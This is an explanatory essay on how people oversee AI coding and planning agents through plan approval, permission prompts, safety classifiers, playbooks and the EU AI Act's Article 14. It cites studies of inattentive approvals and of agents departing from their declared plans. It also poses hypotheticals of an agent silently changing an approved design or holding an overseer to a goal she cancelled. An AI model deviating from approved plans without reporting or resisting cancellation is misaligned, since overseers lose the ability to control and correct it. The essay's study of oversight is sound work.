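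xAI's Grok Build lets the user comment on particular lines of a plan, request changes or approve it. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, last updated in July 2026, the agent can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, and the user still has to review the plan even if she has set Grok Build to approve actions automatically. But plan mode blocks only the editing tools. The agent can still change files through shell commands, and any helper agents it starts can edit files before she approves the plan.

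Google's Gemini Deep Research, launched in December 2024, drafted a list of things to look up, which the user could revise or approve before it searched the web and wrote a report. Cursor, a code editor, introduced a plan mode in October 2025 that wrote the plan to a file the user could edit. A bad research plan can waste time or produce a misleading report, but it is less likely to damage anything than a bad plan to change files.

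In Claude Code and Grok Build, approval ends plan mode. The user can switch it on again, and the agent can ask her about a problem, but the approval procedure does not require the agent to submit a changed plan for approval. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator, by contrast, shows the user a revised plan and waits for her to accept it.

### Canceling a room booking

Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends having Claude explore the project, then plan, then write code, so that it doesn't solve the wrong problem. In an invented example, a developer who maintains a library's website asks Claude Code to add a way for members to cancel room bookings online.

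In plan mode, Claude reads the booking code and asks how late a member may cancel. The developer says up to 24 hours beforehand. Claude then proposes four steps:

1. Add a "Cancel" button to every booking that is more than 24 hours away.
2. Delete the booking from the database when the member presses the button.
3. Email the member a confirmation.
4. Write tests for the new code.

The developer knows that the library's annual report counts canceled bookings. She opens the plan and changes step 2 so that the website marks the booking as canceled but keeps the record. Then she chooses "Yes, and use auto mode".

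During the work, Claude finds that the database allows only one booking for each room and time, and that canceled bookings still count. If a member cancels, nobody else can book that room for that time. Claude could change this rule or move canceled bookings to a separate table. Both options keep the records, but the annual report reads only the original table, so moving the bookings would make its figures wrong.

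Claude might stop and ask which solution she prefers, but auto mode encourages it to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design, as of March 2026, in which edits to files inside the project do not go to the classifier, because the user can review and reverse them later. Claude could therefore write the code for a separate table without further approval.

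Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists changes to a production database among the actions that the classifier blocks by default, so the classifier would stop Claude from applying the change to the library's live database. Claude would then have to find another approach or ask the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking her for approval.

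The classifier would protect the live database, but there is no reason for it to block the separate table, which is ordinary programming. The developer would have to notice the problem herself when she reviewed the finished code. If she had chosen to approve each edit, she would have seen the table earlier, but she would still have had to recognize that it changed the design she had agreed to.

### How often people refuse

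Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The gap suggests that people give plans more attention, but other differences probably contribute. Most permission requests are for safe, routine commands that even a careful person would approve. People tend to use plan mode for harder tasks, where the first proposal is more likely to need work. A rejection may also be a normal part of planning, since the developer in the example could have chosen "No, keep planning" and asked Claude to correct step 2.

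Many users have reduced the number of permission requests they receive:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active terminal users who have created a rule allowing some shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which has much the same effect.

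Approval habits also differ with experience. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarizes a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does in response to one message. Among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

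At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. The part of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that some people may simply have been adjusting the tool to their preferences as they got to know it. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and later versions extended this to every plan. Automatic approval in newer data will therefore partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

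### Approvals without attention

Before making this change, Anthropic tested whether people noticed a dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943. People also became less careful as they approved more requests, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

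The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the library's developer would. The study also tested approval of single commands, not plans. Still, a refusal rate this low makes it hard to argue that people usually check a command before they click "approve".

The classifier can also misjudge consent. In an earlier test on 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

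The classifier has to determine how much a person agreed to, but a short approval leaves much of that unclear, as the word "yeah" did in the Monroe County recordings. It is also unclear from Anthropic's account whether approving a plan authorizes every action needed to carry it out.

### What developers put into planning

Independent studies suggest that some developers plan more carefully so that they can check less later. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) identifies three strategies for supervising coding agents, one of which is to concentrate effort in planning. One developer asked two models to write plans, had each add good ideas from the other's plan, and had one merge the plans and the other check the result. Developers also kept the plan visible throughout, because they did not trust agents to remember it from the first instruction. One called agents "great at executing, but pretty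 bad at preserving product direction over time".

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects programmers' own accounts of their methods. One asks for a plan without code because the request is vague, and reviews the plan before the agent "goes off and does a ton of work". Another tells the agent exactly how to build something and finds the resulting code much less tiring to review. These programmers chose to write about how they work, so their habits may not be typical.

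Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labor in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read the transcripts, listed the important decisions and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

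This method assigns each decision to one party, which is awkward when they plan together. In the library example, Claude proposed the confirmation email and the developer accepted it without comment. Counting this as her decision would overstate her contribution, but she had the right to refuse, so it wasn't Claude's alone either. The figures also include sessions without a formal plan.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026). Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. An action may leave no trace in the code. For instance, if an agent sent the library's member list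 to an outside website, the finished cancellation feature could still look perfect.

### Whether anyone read the plan

A usage log can record that a user accepted a plan, but not whether she read or understood it. The time she took to accept is weak evidence of either, because she may have been away from her screen. She may also have accepted by mistake. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan.

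A log gives somewhat better evidence when the user changes the plan. The developer's edit to step 2 shows that she had read and understood at least that step. If she had accepted all four steps unchanged, a reader of the log could not tell whether she had considered them carefully or had not paid attention.

Saved plans are similarly limited because they may leave out the discussion that produced them. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* found no clarification of requirements or exploration of designs in the plans it collected from open-source projects.

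Researchers also can't tell from logs why experienced users behave differently. People may learn to trust the agent, or those who dislike approving every action may be more likely to keep using it. Users may also give the agent different tasks as they learn what it does well.

### Less oversight or a different kind

The fall in step-by-step approval has two plausible explanations. One is that people are overseeing agents less because they grow tired of permission requests, stop reading them and eventually switch them off. The broad rules in users' settings and the results with paid testers support this explanation, as do signs that checking declined in the laboratory study of AMBIPOM.

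The other explanation is that people have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and interrupting when something goes wrong. This would explain why experienced users approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often. It may also be a better use of their attention, since someone who isn't answering dozens of routine requests can concentrate on whether the work is going in the right direction.

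However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watching than it appears. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she has less need to interrupt. Longer turns also contain more actions that might prompt an interruption. In Anthropic's later study, each message set off about five actions for novices and about 12 for experts. That study measured expertise in the task, not experience with Claude Code. But if turns grew as much with experience, an increase in interrupted turns from 5% to 9% would mean fewer interruptions per action.

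The 39% rejection rate suggests that many people still use the plan to control the work before it starts. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions include a plan, so this control may be common or fairly rare.

Interrupting also works only if someone is watching and recognizes the problem in time. The library's developer could stop Claude from creating the separate table if she saw it happening and remembered how the annual report worked. She could also undo the change later, because it is only code. An interruption would come too late if Claude had already sent private data to an outside website.

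Some companies now use auto mode when people are unlikely to be watching. According to Anthropic, Nuro runs research agents overnight and receives finished code changes for review by morning. Its staff can still choose what to ask for in the evening and what to accept the next day, but what the agents do in between depends on the classifier and other automatic limits.

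## What joint planning gives a person who must stay in charge

Someone who has to answer for what an agent does has good reasons to plan with it. The two have to say what they are trying to achieve in order to agree on a plan. Mistakes may come to light before the agent acts, and the person can refuse a step she dislikes.

In theory, though, her power to refuse is limited. Allen and colleagues explain that in the collaborative problem-solving model, neither the agent nor the user can "unilaterally decide" the status of a joint goal. The user can reject a proposal, but once both have committed to a goal, the user needs the agent's consent to drop it. This suits colleagues, who should not abandon each other halfway, but a person in charge has to be able to cancel a goal even when the agent disagrees.

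Developers can get around this by writing an agent that accepts every cancellation. Joint-intention theory offers a tidier solution, because it lets partners drop a goal when their reason for it no longer holds. If the agent's only reason for pursuing a goal is that the person authorized it, she can end the commitment by withdrawing her authorization, as long as the message reaches the agent.

### A veto for one side

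Suppose an emergency manager and an agent are evacuating Pacifica, the fictional island from the TRIPS project, and the agent can send vehicles by itself. They have agreed that truck one will take 20 people from Abyss to Delta by the coast road. After the truck leaves, the manager hears that the shelter at Delta has lost power, and she cancels the trip. The agent still estimates that Delta is the safest place. If the agent could hold her to the plan, the truck would keep heading to Delta while they argued.

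An asymmetric rule would let both sides make proposals but give only the manager a veto:

| Move | Manager | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a goal or step | At any time | At any time |
| Object and give reasons | At any time | At any time |
| Add a step to the plan | Once the agent confirms that it can do the step | Once the manager accepts |
| Cancel a goal or step | Alone, with immediate effect | Only by proposing it to the manager |
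| Depart from the plan | By telling the agent | Only after reporting the problem and getting an answer, except for emergency actions agreed beforehand |

Under this rule, the agent can warn the manager that Delta is still safer than Abyss, but it has to stop the trip first. It can't just switch off, because 20 people are in a truck on a coast road in a storm. The manager and the agent therefore need to agree in advance on a safe way to stop, such as driving to the nearest high ground and waiting there.

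If the agent learns that the road ahead has flooded, it has to tell the manager before choosing another route. Joint-intention theory also requires partners to inform each other, but the duty arises after one of them has privately given up the goal. An overseer needs to know earlier, while she can still choose. The exception for emergency actions covers cases where waiting would be dangerous. For example, the truck could turn back from the water at once, but not set off for a different town.

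The agent can still decline to start something, as Chester did when it refused to go beyond a doctor's instructions. The manager can then find another way, such as calling the driver herself, but the agent would take the decision away from her if it refused to stop. Her veto also lets her cancel a rescue that would have succeeded, and the agent's warning is the only protection against this.

### Stated goals and early errors

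Planning together brings out people's goals, but not reliably. Users of TRIPS often named a step without saying what it was for, and people working with the spreadsheet agent mentioned more new requirements when answering its questions than after seeing its plan. An overseer who wants explicit goals should probably have the agent ask for them.

People can catch errors early only if the errors are already in the plan and someone notices them. Most of the people who could not edit the faulty currency plan trusted it. Even a careful reader may learn little from a plan about how it will turn out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had a language model grade agents' plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3. The correlation between a plan's grade and the agent's success was never above 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a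 perfect match.

That result may understate the value of reading plans. Nearly all the average grades were above 2.4, so there were few bad plans to detect. A person who knew the situation might also have judged the plans better than the model did. But many of the plans that looked good still failed.

### Who writes the first draft

Whoever drafts a plan decides which options the other person sees. When CWMS analyzed food insecurity in Sudan, it chose the measure and the planting dates to test, and the analyst agreed to every proposal. CWMS tried only dates within a month of the usual one, so planting six weeks early could not have come out best.

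One remedy is for people to work out their own plan before they see the agent's, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the 2005 workshop proceedings edited by Ferguson and colleagues, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe Weasel, a program that suggests what an enemy force might do. They cite an earlier study of another planning tool, in which people were less likely to adopt the computer's flawed solutions if they had explored the problem first. With Weasel, four of the five people who copied a mistake had produced their own solutions beforehand, though five people are too few to settle the question.

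Asking for several plans may help more. Weasel left possibilities off a list, but people's solutions were still better on average with its help. The earlier tool recommended a single risky solution, and people did worse with it. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this second kind of error may be more dangerous. The manager could ask for one plan by road, one by air and one that keeps people where they are. If the agent writes all three, she should also ask which options it ruled out.

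### Playbooks and the freedom left in a plan

A plan to "evacuate Abyss by truck" doesn't specify who boards first or whether the driver should wait for latecomers. Christopher Miller, in the same proceedings, regards some freedom of this kind as the purpose of delegation. He was writing about military operators who might have to control several unmanned vehicles at once while under fire. The operator keeps overall responsibility and can give loose or precise instructions, depending on the time available.

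Miller lists five ways to delegate, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. The examples here are invented:

| What the supervisor provides | Example | What the subordinate must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Everyone in Abyss reaches Delta by 6 p.m. | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Send truck one by the coast road, then the helicopter | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
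| Something to avoid | Don't use the river bridge | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | Stop at the clinic | Do it, or report that it can't |
| A policy | Moving patients matters more than moving supplies | Aim for the most valuable outcome |

His "playbook" takes its name from team sports, where a coach calls a play and the players know what it involves. In a prototype for planning missions with unmanned aircraft, the operator chooses a play such as "Airfield Denial" and must then supply a target, a home base and two meeting points. The play defines the mission as flying in, attacking and flying out, and the planner can fill in the rest. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, the planner reports that no plan will work.

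The operator can also specify any part of the play herself, down to individual maneuvers that the aircraft's software can execute. In extreme cases, she can get a workable plan for several aircraft with five selections.

A play has an advantage over a plan in ordinary sentences because its name has a fixed meaning for both the overseer and the agent. The overseer can leave most of the play open and restrict only the parts that worry her. But someone has to write the plays in advance, and people give general-purpose agents tasks that no play covers.

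Miller described this work as a proof of concept. His group had built only parts of it, in separate systems, and had not yet tested it rigorously with people. He also warned that delegating to a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

### Does the agent do what it said?

Approving a plan gives a person control only if the agent then follows it. Oota and colleagues tested whether agents follow their own plans, using three open-weight models on four benchmarks covering household tasks, software repair and website use. Each model wrote a plan, then chose one action at a time with the plan in its context. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

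Only 12% to 45% of runs passed on three of the benchmarks, depending on the model, and 42% to 68% passed on the fourth, which used websites. Agents did worse on longer plans. For household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

These figures need some caution because the program's verdicts agreed only weakly with those of two people who judged 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program scored 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. The two people scored only 0.35 with each other. If careful readers cannot agree on whether an agent followed its plan, the plan may be worded too loosely for anyone to hold the agent to it.

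The best reply is to build the plan into the program that runs the agent, which then hands out the steps in order. This guarantees the order but not that the agent finishes. When Oota and colleagues had agents follow a fixed plan for household tasks without revising it, the agents completed the whole plan in only 54% to 73% of tasks before they ran out of moves. They succeeded more often than agents that merely had their plan in view, by 36 percentage points for one model, eight for another and one for the third. Other ways of enforcing a plan did better, but for two of the models, the best of these methods had more chances to succeed because it tried several plans and kept the best result.

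Agents also depart from plans that people write for them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which coding agents fixed bugs. The standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and check the fix. The software did not enforce this order.

Liu and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

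Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run, and order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases outside the plan. An agent that finds and fixes the code but skips both kinds of test gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is about 0.63.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Agents also fixed some bugs only when they had no plan, because under the standard plan they had written a faulty test and then kept trying to make it pass. Other departures overrode the instructions. Devstral-small still wrote the reproduction test first when the plan put the fix before it.

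Reminding agents of the plan every five steps improved compliance for one model, left it about the same for the others and raised the success rate for all. Newer models may follow plans better than the ones in either study, but a user who edits a plan can't assume that the agent will follow her changes.

An agent's departure from the plan can be an improvement, so requiring the agent to report departures is more useful than banning them. Software could help enforce this requirement if the plan's steps are easy to check. Liu and colleagues' program sorted single actions into phases almost exactly as two people did, with an agreement of 0.99. Sorting single actions is easier than judging a whole run, but the result suggests that a program could reliably alert a manager that an agent had skipped its tests. A program could also check "truck one leaves Abyss by 2 p.m.", but "give priority to vulnerable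 residents" would be hard to check.

### More plans than anyone can read

Suppose the manager supervises 12 agents, each of which sends her a revised ten-step plan every hour. If she spends 30 seconds on each step, reading the plans takes the whole hour. She would probably start skimming, like the people in the laboratory whose checking declined and the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands.

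Miller's policies let a person guide many agents without reading every plan. One of his prototypes managed scarce communications capacity on a battlefield. Commanders rated the importance of different kinds of request in advance, from 0 to 1, and the system served the most important ones first. A request for weather information might be worth 0.2 in general but 0.8 if it came from a reconnaissance team and met certain other conditions. The system used the first statement that matched a request, so commanders had to put specific statements before general ones, or the reconnaissance team's request would get 0.2.

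Policies can also combine the wishes of several people. In Miller's illustration, a commander values a request at 0.9. Her superior values it at 0.5 and has specified that his figure replaces hers. The next commander up values it at 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5, giving a final value of 0.6.

The emergency manager could set a policy that moving patients comes first, and then review only exceptions and irreversible actions. But she would have to foresee what will matter, and any mistake in the policy would affect every agent that follows it. If she forgot to mention people who can't walk, all 12 agents might leave them until last.

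### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act currently requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Safeguards should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organization that uses it to carry out.

The people in charge must be able to override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use it at all. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Like the manager's veto, these powers do not depend on the system's agreement.

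The EU AI Act lists emergency dispatch as a high-risk use. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes the entry, which covers classifying emergency calls, dispatching first responders or setting dispatch priorities, and sorting emergency patients by urgency.

A system can be on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a program that recommends where to send staff to contain a wildfire, which is high-risk even though it only supports the staff's decisions. A program that interprets weather risks before a probable emergency, to help analysts and a commander decide where to place firefighters, can be exempt because its task is preparatory and people evaluate and confirm the assessment. An evacuation agent that recommended which rescue crews to send where would be more like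 the first program than the second.

Medical systems can also be high-risk if they are medical devices, or safety components of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. An assistant that recommends dose changes, like the one in the ASSIST-HF trial, would probably qualify. Chester is harder to classify, because its developers meant it only to relay existing instructions and drug information.

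None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as dispatch, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. For medical devices and other regulated products, it is now August 2, 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the longer delay happened mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready.

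Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, which would include many dispatch systems, must comply by August 2, 2030 whether or not their design changes. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit requirements such as Article 14 for medical devices where the law on those devices already gives equal protection.

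### What plan approval would satisfy

Approving a plan would meet only part of Article 14:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What plan approval contributes |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Shows what the agent intends, but not what it does afterwards |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Nothing by itself, and a plausible plan may make the tendency worse |
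| Interpret its output correctly | Helps if the plan includes reasons and assumptions |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Lets her refuse before the work starts, but not undo it later |
| Interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt | Nothing, because this needs a control that works during the task |

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve a plan before the system acts. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

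The article also does not explicitly require an agent to report before it departs from an approved plan. The closest requirement is that overseers can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. A dispatch system with a working stop button could still send truck one by a different road without telling the manager, who would then have no reason to press the button.
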